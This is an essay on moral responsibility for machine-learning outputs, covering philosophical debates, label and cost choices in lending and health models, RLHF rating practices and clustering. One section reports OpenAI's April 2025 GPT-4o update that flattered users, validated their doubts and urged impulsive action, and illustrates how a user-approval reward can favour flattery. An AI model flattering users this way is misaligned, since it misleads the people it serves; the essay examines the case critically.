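*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) argues that losing control does not remove responsibility. Parents who fail to look after their children properly may be responsible for the damage the children do, and factory owners for damage done by their workers. Producers are responsible for harm to consumers on an even looser connection, under the old principle that whoever takes the benefits also takes the burdens. *Learning robots interacting with humans* (Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, 2008) repeats the objection, and *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) adds strict liability as an obvious example.

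These cases refute part of Matthias's claim. He treated moral and legal responsibility together and concluded that the maker could be neither morally responsible nor liable, yet familiar rules do make people pay for things they couldn't control. However, Marino and Tamburrini accept that the supposed gap concerns moral responsibility, and they fill it with a duty to compensate, like the dog owner's. The neglectful parents are also a weak example, because they could control whether they supervised their children.

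The handbook chapter has a better test of the moral claim. A driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure could cause an accident, drives anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the steering wheel during the seizure but is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk.

Matthias could accept this verdict and keep his first premise if earlier control counts, as it does for Duff's driver who never had the steering checked. But then a developer could no longer escape responsibility just by pointing out that the network was running on its own when it refused Ana. Responsibility would depend on what the developer controlled during design and what they knew, or should have known, at that point. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows for a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

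### What the maker can predict

Marino and Tamburrini reject Matthias's conclusion, but they support his second premise better than he did. They discuss a mathematical theory called probably approximately correct learning, which can guarantee, roughly, that with a probability of 95% the trained system will be wrong in at most 1% of cases. Such a guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice, such as that the training examples contain no wrong labels. It also doesn't limit how bad the errors will be. If a bank decides 10,000 applications and gets 1% of them wrong, the guarantee doesn't identify the 100 people affected, and all of them could live in North.

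Matthias is right that a developer usually can't predict every output, but a developer may still be able to predict the kinds of output that will occur. As the handbook chapter points out, the user of a self-driving car doesn't know when or where it will have an accident, but does know that it could hit a cyclist. Matthias would reply that this is only statistical knowledge, which he calls "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

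People are often responsible for harms they could predict only as statistics. A factory owner who pours poison into a river can't say which villagers downstream will fall ill, but that doesn't excuse him. The makers of the cancer program have a better defence, because they were trying to save lives. That affects whether they are to blame, but they still knew about the false alarms.

### Who decided to have such machines?

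Johnson argues that technology can't force a responsibility gap on anyone. For a gap to arise, people would have to build and adopt machines that nobody can understand or control, and accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. A society could adopt the machines and still insist that their makers answer for them. Johnson sees accountability as a relation in which some people owe others an explanation. Technology affects who owes it but doesn't determine this, which is settled by laws, professional codes and shared expectations. Johnson also favors keeping people responsible because it keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

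Matthias could agree with most of this. He didn't deny that a society could choose to blame the makers, but he worried that this would be unjust when they lacked control. A village could agree to blame its baker for bad weather, but the weather still wouldn't be the baker's fault. Johnson's argument works better for answerability, which doesn't depend on fault. It also casts doubt on Matthias's assumption that people can't do without learning machines. That may be true of a particular hospital or elevator, but it has to be argued in each case. The bank, for example, already had a three-line program as an alternative.

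Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise think that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one kind of gap, in culpability, or deserved blame. They identify three others:

- People may become less able to explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on an opaque program, for example, may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is right and nobody is to blame.
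- Citizens may not get explanations for the decisions of public agencies.
- Designers and users may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may not be able or motivated to fulfil it.

They add that gaps in culpability are older than learning machines, which fits the Therac-25 accidents. But they still take Matthias's problem seriously, because learning systems give more people a legitimate excuse, and people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm.

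### Careful parents and a drunk

Eight years before Matthias's paper, *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks* (Bechtel 1996) compared the designers of AI systems to parents. Some children grow up to do great harm in ways nobody could have predicted, but people don't hold the parents responsible if they did their best to bring the child up well. Bechtel thinks designers who have taken due precautions deserve the same treatment.

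Another philosopher, Larry May, suggested to Bechtel in conversation that designers who knowingly build something whose behaviour they can't foresee might be responsible in a similar way to a drunk person. A drunk's behaviour may be hard to predict, but people still hold the drunk responsible for having got drunk. Bechtel objected that people build AI systems because they expect them to do a lot of good, which isn't true of getting drunk.

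The comparison with parents fails for the loan network in several ways. People who excuse the parents of an adult criminal can still blame the criminal, but if they excuse the bank, only the network is left to blame. Bechtel assumed that researchers would develop agents that make decisions much as humans do and have their own motives, and the comparison may suit such agents. The bank also trained its network for a single purpose, whereas parents don't choose the purpose of their child's life. The bank can test the network before using it, monitor it afterwards and switch it off. Parents have no such powers over their adult children, and it would be wrong to give them any.

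The age of the child matters too. Sparrow also uses the comparison but limits it to children who have left their parents' care. In Marino and Tamburrini's version, the children are young and their neglectful parents are responsible. A bank that still runs its own network and can retrain it at any time seems closer to the parent of a small child.

May is right that an earlier choice can make a person responsible for unpredictable behaviour. But unpredictability alone doesn't explain why people blame drunk drivers, because someone who takes a new medicine and has a reaction nobody had recorded also behaves unpredictably and isn't to blame. Drunk drivers are to blame because everyone knows that drinking makes crashes more likely, and because they could have taken a taxi. May's designers know only that they can't foresee what their system will do. For the comparison to hold, May would have to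 add that the designers knew what sort of harm to expect and had a reasonable alternative.

It also isn't clear whether the drunk is responsible only for getting drunk or also for the injuries he caused. If a developer is responsible only for building an unpredictable system, Matthias's responsibility gap remains for the system's outputs.

A better comparison than either of these may be a driver who takes an allergy pill that makes some people drowsy. The pill benefits the driver, which fits Bechtel's argument, and the danger comes from an earlier choice, which fits May's. If the driver later falls asleep at the wheel, it matters whether the leaflet mentioned drowsiness, whether the driver read it and whether the pharmacy sold a pill without that effect. Bechtel's conclusion allows similar questions, because he excuses only designers who took due precautions. The bank would have to show that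 it had checked what its labels measured and who it was refusing.

### The argument from design choices

People who hold developers responsible can put their case in four premises:

1. A trained network's outputs depend on its data, target, labels and objective.
2. People chose these, and could have chosen otherwise.
3. Those people knew, or could have found out, what kinds of output their choice favours.
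4. Whoever makes such a choice is responsible for outputs of those kinds.

It follows that the people who made the choices are responsible for outputs of the kinds their choices favour.

This conclusion doesn't directly contradict the claim that nobody could have predicted one particular output. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the elevator would strand this executive on this day, although the manufacturer knew that its objective allowed very long waits for a few people. Matthias could accept this and still deny that the manufacturer is responsible for the executive's wait. The argument from design choices has to extend responsibility from the kind of output to the individual case, as people do when they hold the factory owner responsible for each villager's illness.

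Testing the claim that outputs depend on design choices takes experiments. Somebody has to train a network twice, changing only one choice, and compare the outputs for the same people. A difference in some outputs isn't enough evidence, because outputs may also change for reasons nobody chose. For example, training usually starts from random weights, so two runs with identical data and objectives can disagree about a borderline applicant. If one such run refuses Ana a loan and the other grants it, the bank's choices alone don't explain her refusal. Systems trained without human labels need separate evidence, as do systems like the elevator that keep learning from what happens around them.

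To show that somebody could have chosen otherwise, a critic has to identify the choice, the person who made it and an alternative that was available at the time. Records of rejected options would be good evidence. This is harder when a developer uses another company's data or adopts a standard objective without thinking about it. A developer who could have changed a default setting had a choice in a sense, but it may be unfair to expect them to have examined every default. The alternative also has to be realistic. The makers of the cancer program, for example, couldn't have chosen a program that made no errors.

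Foresight is even harder to establish, and it depends heavily on how the critic describes the kind of output. Every developer can foresee "mistakes", but that knowledge is too vague to help anyone choose between two designs, and nobody could have foreseen "a refusal for Ana". The critic needs a description in between, such as "refusals for people in North who would have repaid", and then has to show that a test the developer could reasonably have run would have revealed the pattern.

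Matthias imagines a difficult case in which an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers by experiment that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Someone made battery life one of the things the robot was meant to improve. It is less clear whether they could have foreseen that it would gallop, but they might have expected it to try new ways of moving, and they could have limited its speed indoors.

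The fourth premise is a moral claim, so it needs a moral argument rather than an experiment. It also doesn't specify the kind of responsibility involved. If it refers to blameworthiness, the cancer program is a counterexample, because the programmer chose the unanimity rule, knew that it favoured false alarms and, if Matthias is right, did nothing wrong. The premise is more plausible for answerability, which Kiener extends even to the unlucky lorry driver. A defender of the argument could also keep blameworthiness and add a condition, such as that the person had no adequate justification for the choice. The programmer would then not be blameworthy, but a bank that kept the postcode only because it was already in the records might be.

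## Where human judgment enters supervised learning

Before the bank can train its lending network, someone has to decide whose records to use, what to predict, and which entry in the records will count as the right answer. Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is and how high a risk score must be before the bank refuses a loan. None of these decisions appears in the network as a written rule, but each can change who gets a loan.

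### Whose records go in

*Responsible AI*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a loan model trained only on data from high-income neighbourhoods, which could put applicants from poorer areas at a disadvantage. Such a network would be trained on few people like Ana, so it would have to score her by extrapolating from people who earn several times as much.

LaCroix and Prince describe a similar failure in PULSE, a program that turns blurry portraits into sharp ones. Its developers trained it on photographs of mostly white celebrities. When somebody gave it a blurry picture of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man.

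A sample can be unrepresentative without anyone planning it. Hospital records, for instance, cover people who went to hospital, who tend to be older than the general population. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates this by letting traits such as age, income, housing and health insurance affect which patients enter the data. A developer who uses whatever records are available also makes a choice, though a less deliberate one than leaving out a neighbourhood.

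### One set of applicants, three labels

LaCroix and Prince point out that choosing a model's goal requires a value judgment. So far the bank has wanted to predict who will fail to repay. It might instead want to predict whom its experienced loan officers would approve, or which loans will make money. The bank could get labels for any of these from its old files.

Suppose the files cover 800 past applicants in four equal groups. The numbers are invented, and the percentages for "repaid" and "profitable" are shares of the people who got a loan.

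| Income | Missed payments | Applied | Approved by an officer | Repaid | Profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 171 (95%) | 72 (40%) |
| High | 2 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 112 (80%) | 98 (70%) |
| Low | 0 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 57 (95%) | 42 (70%) |
| Low | 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) |

In this comparison, a label of 1 means the good outcome. Given enough examples, a network that minimises the average squared error will give each group a score equal to the share of its members labelled 1. We assume the bank lends to every group that scores above one half.

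If the label is "repaid", the bank lends to everyone except people with low incomes and two missed payments. If the label is "approved by an officer", it lends only to people with high incomes. If the label is "profitable", it lends to high earners who have missed payments and low earners who haven't. It turns away high earners with no missed payments because many of them repay early, and the interest doesn't cover the cost of arranging the loan. The inputs, architecture and training procedure are the same in all three cases.

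A network trained on the "approved" label learns to imitate the loan officers, including their reluctance to lend to low earners. Yet among borrowers with clean records, low earners repaid just as often as high earners.

The bank can't yet conclude that the officers were wrong, because it knows about repayment only for the 400 people who got a loan. The officers turned down 140 of the 200 low earners with clean records, and they may have approved the safest 60. The true repayment rate for the group is 98.5% if all 140 would have repaid, and 28.5% if none would have.

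The developer has to decide how to treat the refused applicants, since no one knows whether they would have repaid. Leaving them out of the training data amounts to assuming that they resemble the people who got loans. Counting them all as failures to repay lowers the scores of the four groups to 85.5%, 56%, 28.5% and 4%, and the network then lends only to high earners, just like the one trained on the officers' approvals. So the officers' judgment can still influence the network through the treatment of missing data, even when the label is called "repaid". The bank could find out more by lending to a random selection of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some losses.

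### When cost stood in for illness

American health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the program's inputs, its scores and the objective behind them, which outsiders rarely see. The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year to calculate a risk score for the next, and race was not an input. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

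The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

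The cause was the label the developer chose. The health systems wanted to find people who needed care, but the developer had trained the program to predict what each patient would cost. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

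To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models that differed in only one design choice, the label. They trained all three on the same two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
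| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but the model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients. That would matter to a health system that mainly wanted to save money, which was part of the purpose of these care programs. So the cost label had some justification, but it suited saving money better than finding sick patients.

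The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined cost and health, but kept the inputs and the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

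The researchers had released an artificial dataset that resembles the real records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) used it to train two models on the faulty cost label. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

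Extra information can make a model worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with two people who have identical arrest records, one of whom lives where the police patrol heavily. It takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so that person has probably committed fewer, but they are also more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their score, which makes it a better prediction of arrest but a worse measure of crime. The general advice is to drop an input if, once the other inputs are taken into account, it rises with the label but falls with the target, or the reverse. The bank's postcode input could cause the same problem if staff recorded late payments more strictly in North than in South.

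A developer may not need much data to notice a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a testing method identified the least biased label using 1,024 patients from the cost case, 3% of the available data.

### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

The labels in the health case came from bills. In many other projects, people write the labels one at a time, and their answers depend on the question they are asked.

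In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and paid online workers to label them. One group, which never saw the code, answered three yes-or-no factual questions about each item, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if any answer was yes. Another group read the code and decided whether each item broke it. Every item got 20 labels of each kind.

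The two methods should agree, because an item breaks the code if and only if it has one of the features. But the factual questions produced more violations, by under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify. The gap remained when the researchers told the first group what the answers were for, such as that the clothes were meant for an office or a school.

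The difference carried over into trained networks. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the factual labels wrongly flagged more items as violations. On average, their accuracy fell by as much as if 20 to 40% of the labels had been corrupted or 50 to 95% of the training data removed.

Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which method is correct. The factual labels may be better, and people may be too lenient when they pass judgment. The dress codes were also invented, so the results don't prove that the gap would be as large for real rules with real penalties. But a company that wants software to enforce a dress code has to ask its labellers for either facts or judgments, and asking for facts will probably produce a harsher system.

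Language models now do some of this labelling, and their errors also need interpretation. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job postings as remote or not remote, and its mistakes reduced the estimated effect of remote work to 0.086, when the true value was 0.150. Correcting the remote postings it had missed brought the estimate back to 0.153, but correcting the postings it had wrongly labelled remote did not help. Checking only the postings labelled "remote" would therefore have missed the problem.

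### The price of each mistake

A developer also decides how much each kind of mistake matters. In the bank's original records, a label of 1 meant that the borrower failed to repay, so the network can make a miss (a low score for someone who fails to repay) or raise a false alarm (a high score for someone who would have repaid). The objective can give each a separate weight:

```
J = (1/N) × Σ [ C_miss × yᵢ × (1 - sᵢ)²  +  C_false × (1 - yᵢ) × sᵢ² ]
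```

Training reduces J. N is the number of past borrowers, and Σ adds up the expression in brackets over all of them. For borrower number i, yᵢ is the label, 1 or 0, and sᵢ is the network's score. C_miss and C_false are the weights on the two kinds of error. Because yᵢ is either 1 or 0, only one half of the bracket counts for each borrower. If both weights are 1, J is the ordinary average squared error, and Ben, who failed to repay and scored 0.39, adds about 0.37 to the sum. With C_miss set to 9, he adds about 3.35, so training puts much more emphasis on raising the scores of people like him.

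The bank then needs a cut-off. Suppose an applicant will fail to repay with probability p. If the bank refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it lends, it makes a mistake with probability p. It does better on average to refuse when lending has the higher expected cost:

```
p × C_miss > (1 - p) × C_false
p × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false
p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)
```

If a bad loan loses the bank 9,000 and a good one would have earned it 1,000, the cut-off is 1,000 / 10,000, or 0.1. Whenever a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag every case with a probability above 0.1. The bank's original cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. An applicant with Ben's score of 0.39 gets a loan if the cut-off is 0.5 but is refused if it is 0.1. The same is true of high earners with two missed payments, 20% of whom failed to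 repay in the table of past applicants.

The formula assumes that the scores are probabilities, so that about 20 in every 100 people with a score of 0.2 fail to repay. The scores no longer match these rates if the developer has already put the costs into the training objective. With weights of 9 and 1, a group in which 20% fail to repay gets a score of 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.8), or about 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank then refuses the same people as it would with a cut-off of 0.1 on the unweighted scores. A developer who used both the weights and the 0.1 cut-off would count the costs twice, and the bank would refuse anyone whose real risk was above about 1.2%.

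The figure of 1,000 for a false alarm covers only the bank's lost profit. A person who would have repaid also loses when the bank refuses, perhaps by having to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. If that costs them 8,000 and the bank counts it, a false alarm costs 9,000 and the cut-off goes back up to 0.5. A bad loan can hurt the borrower as well, and counting that harm would lower the cut-off. The records may help to estimate these amounts, but they can't determine whose losses the bank ought to count. Matthias's programmer faced the same problem when he accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

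The formula may also explain the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found. One interpretation they offer, but did not test directly, is that people treat both errors alike when describing a picture but worry more about a wrongful accusation when judging whether somebody broke a rule. A labeller who thinks a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as an overlooked violation should say "violation" only when more than two thirds sure. If this interpretation is right, labellers apply their own unrecorded cut-off before the developer sets one.

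### Who rates a chatbot's answers

For language models, developers ask people which of several answers is better, a much vaguer question than whether a dog is large. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, and if several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any answer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

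The philosopher Coyne asks what the raters are supposed to do, and finds that the answer varies by developer. In 2022, the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the raters' instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room and generally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. These raters applied the researchers' judgment to more cases than the researchers had time to rate themselves.

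Anthropic's researchers took another approach the same year. They mostly let their raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and they didn't select raters for agreement. Coyne interprets this as treating raters as a source of evidence. Other researchers have proposed treating raters as something like a jury that represents the public and has some authority to decide. Somebody still has to choose the jury, and in one such system the developer specifies which groups should determine the output and in what proportions.

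These differences affect who can be held responsible. A developer can hardly blame raters for the result if they only copy its views, but it has at least some reason to defer to them if they are independent experts or representatives. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its raters as independent while training them to agree with its staff. Blame then appears to move to the raters, although the company kept most of the control.

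Raters may not know which of these jobs they have. OpenAI told its raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that this doesn't tell them whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

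Raters often disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. At least two people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the conflict because it includes differences of a single point. But even among raters of the same sex, ethnicity or political leaning, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a stricter measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On average, men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

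The researchers then trained seven language models on different parts of the data. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158, and training only on answers where all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. The last reduction may be smaller partly because there was less training data, since raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers. Still, how to combine ratings is a design choice, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

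Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the ratings express stable preferences at all. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and they change their answers when the wording changes. When the researchers removed the least self-consistent raters from two collections of ratings, the majority verdict about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who keeps the inconsistent raters would therefore train on a noticeably different idea of harm from one who drops them, although both could truthfully say that they had asked people.

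Written principles reduce the need for raters. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answers fit them. Coyne points out that such principles are usually specific enough to reflect some of their writers' preferences, whereas an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" reflects hardly any. The model still has to interpret the principles, using what it learned from a very large body of text. The few people who write the principles therefore take over much of the judgment that hundreds of raters used to exercise. Some developers have asked a representative outside group to write the principles. This gives the public more say, but the developer still chooses the group and the method.

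### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

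OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented scores shows how a new signal can do that. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 from users.

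| Weight on users' clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Once the clicks count for more than 37.5% of the total, training favours flattery, even if nobody writes a rule telling the model to flatter people or wants it to. OpenAI's written principles discouraged flattery.

People also made the final decision. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It went with the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This is roughly what a defender of the argument from design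 choices would say.

The case is weaker evidence about causes than the health study. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and several things changed at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The company did not publish a comparison that removed only the new reward signal. The decision to release the model despite the testers' doubts is much better documented, because OpenAI itself describes it.

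### "We only copied society"

A developer might argue that the unfairness was already in the records made by doctors, police officers and loan officers, and that the network merely learned from them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls data "a social mirror". For example, police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans, and patients with poor access to care often go undiagnosed. LaCroix and Prince agree that even complete and representative data will carry the bias of an unjust society, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by collecting more.

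No software company caused health systems to spend less on Black patients, but the choice of training label affected how many Black patients a model put in its top group. The hospital's files contained both the bills and the diagnoses of the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when a model was trained on the bills and 26.7% when a model was trained on the diagnoses. The same society had produced both sets of records, so social inequality doesn't account for the difference. The diagnoses are not a perfect record of illness either, and if doctors overlook more illness in Black patients, even the second model underestimates their needs.

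When the bank trains its network on the officers' approvals, it turns a record of their past decisions into a policy for future applicants. Low earners with clean records then get even fewer chances to repay a loan, so the bank's next set of training data will contain even less evidence in their favour.

Developers have a better excuse for using a flawed label when nobody has a good one. No agency records every crime, so a developer who wants to predict offending has to use arrests or convictions instead. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the true offences for their study of the problem. A developer in this position can't switch to an accurate label, but can still leave neighbourhood out of the model's inputs, check the results under several assumptions about unrecorded crime, or decline to sell the product.

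The manufacturer of the health program has a different excuse, which is that it did what everyone else did. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used programs of this kind by how well they predicted cost. That makes the choice to predict cost easier to understand, but the manufacturer could have chosen differently, and it helped test an alternative after the researchers showed it the problem. It is harder to say whether the company should have looked for the problem earlier, since its program had seemed to work by the usual measures of accuracy.

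## Where human judgment enters unsupervised learning

The health program went wrong because of its label. Training without labels spares developers from choosing between bills and diagnoses as the right answer, but it may not prevent social bias. Experiments with image networks in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) suggest that self-supervised learning is not free of such bias. The paper reports that people often assume it is because they blame labelled data for the bias.

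The belief is partly right. If the bank sorts its applicants into groups without labels, no loan officer's past refusal enters the process as a correct answer. But people still have to settle several things:

- where the data comes from and what to filter out of it
- which features to measure, and on what scale
- what makes two examples similar
- how many groups to look for
- what a self-supervised network has to predict
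- what to call the results

### Four applicants in two groups

Suppose the bank wants to divide its applicants into two groups and send each group a different offer. Four people have applied.

| Applicant | Income (euros) | Age |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 25 |
| B | 32,000 | 60 |
| C | 60,000 | 27 |
| D | 62,000 | 62 |

The bank uses k-means, a popular method of clustering, which means sorting examples into groups by similarity. The letter k stands for the number of groups, which the developer chooses. The program begins with k provisional centres. It assigns each applicant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the applicants assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes groups. The aim is to make this number as small as possible:

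```
error = sum over all applicants of
        (income - average income of the group)²
      + (age    - average age of the group)²
```

With income in thousands of euros, a group made up of A and C has an average income of 45 and an average age of 26. Each person is 15 away from the average income and 1 away from the average age, and so adds 225 + 1 = 226 to the error. B and D also add 226 each, so the total error is 904. The developer can calculate the error for the other ways of making two pairs, and then repeat the calculations with income in single euros.

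| Grouping | Error with income in thousands | Error with income in euros |
|---|---|---|
| A and C, B and D (young and old) | 904 | 900,000,004 |
| A and B, C and D (poor and rich) | 1,229 | 4,001,225 |
| A and D, B and C | 2,133 | 904,001,229 |

The best grouping separates young from old when income is in thousands of euros, but poor from rich when it is in euros. Putting one person alone and the other three together is never the best option. Writing 30 as 30,000 makes every difference in income a thousand times larger and its square a million times larger, so age hardly counts. The best grouping switches from age to income when the unit of income drops below about 857 euros. An employee who exports a spreadsheet in euros would probably not realize that this decides whether the bank groups people by age or by income.

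Developers usually deal with this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, so that the unit makes no difference. For these four people, the error becomes 3.995 for young against old and 4.005 for poor against rich, so grouping by age gives the smaller error by about a quarter of one percent. But dividing by the spread means deciding that a typical difference in age matters as much as a typical difference in income. Nothing in the four records supports that decision, which depends on what the bank wants the groups for.

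The starting centres can also affect the result. If the program starts from A and C with income in thousands, it groups B with A and D with C, then stops because everyone is already nearest to their own centre. This grouping separates poor from rich, with an error of 1,229, but a better one exists. Developers therefore tend to run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error.

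The number of groups can't be chosen by minimizing the error, because the error falls to zero when each person has their own group. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) describes a common remedy, the elbow method, which picks the number of groups that brings the largest proportional drop in the error. With income in thousands, going from one group to two divides the error by 2.4, and going from two to three divides it by 2, so the method picks two. Someone still has to decide to use the elbow method, which excludes a single group and one group per person from the start.

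K-means returns only group numbers, so people have to supply the names. A and C have an average income of 45,000 and an average age of 26. A marketing department might call them "young professionals" and offer them a credit card. A risk department might call the same two people "short credit histories" and check them more strictly.

The groups don't always depend on the developer's choices. If B and C swapped ages, the bank would have two young people on low incomes and two older people on high incomes. K-means would find those two groups whether the developer measured income in euros, measured it in thousands of euros, or divided each variable by its spread. The developer's choices matter most when the data supports several groupings about equally well. The bank won't know whether its data does unless it tries more than one scaling.

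### Three properties that no clustering method can combine

There may be no method for the bank to use that any reasonable person would accept. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, listed three simple properties that such a method might have and proved that no method has all three. His proof covers any function that takes the distances between at least two points and divides the points into groups.

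- Scale-invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible division of the points, there are some distances for which the method returns that division.
- Consistency: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

To see the conflict, suppose that a method has all three properties and that the bank applies it to four people. By richness, the method puts all four in separate groups for some table of distances, P, and in one group for another table, Q. Say the largest distance in P is 10 and the smallest in Q is 2. If every distance in Q is multiplied by 5, scale-invariance requires the method to still return one group.

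But every distance in the enlarged table is at least 10, and so at least as large as the same distance in P. Since the method puts everyone in a separate group when given P, going from P to the enlarged table only moves people in different groups further apart. By consistency, the method must therefore return four groups. It can't return both one group and four, so no such method exists.

Kleinberg's scale-invariance condition requires a clustering method to produce the same groups when every distance is multiplied by the same number. It does not cover the switch from thousands of euros to euros, which rescaled income but not age. K-means with a fixed number of groups satisfies the condition and still gives the bank different groups after the switch.

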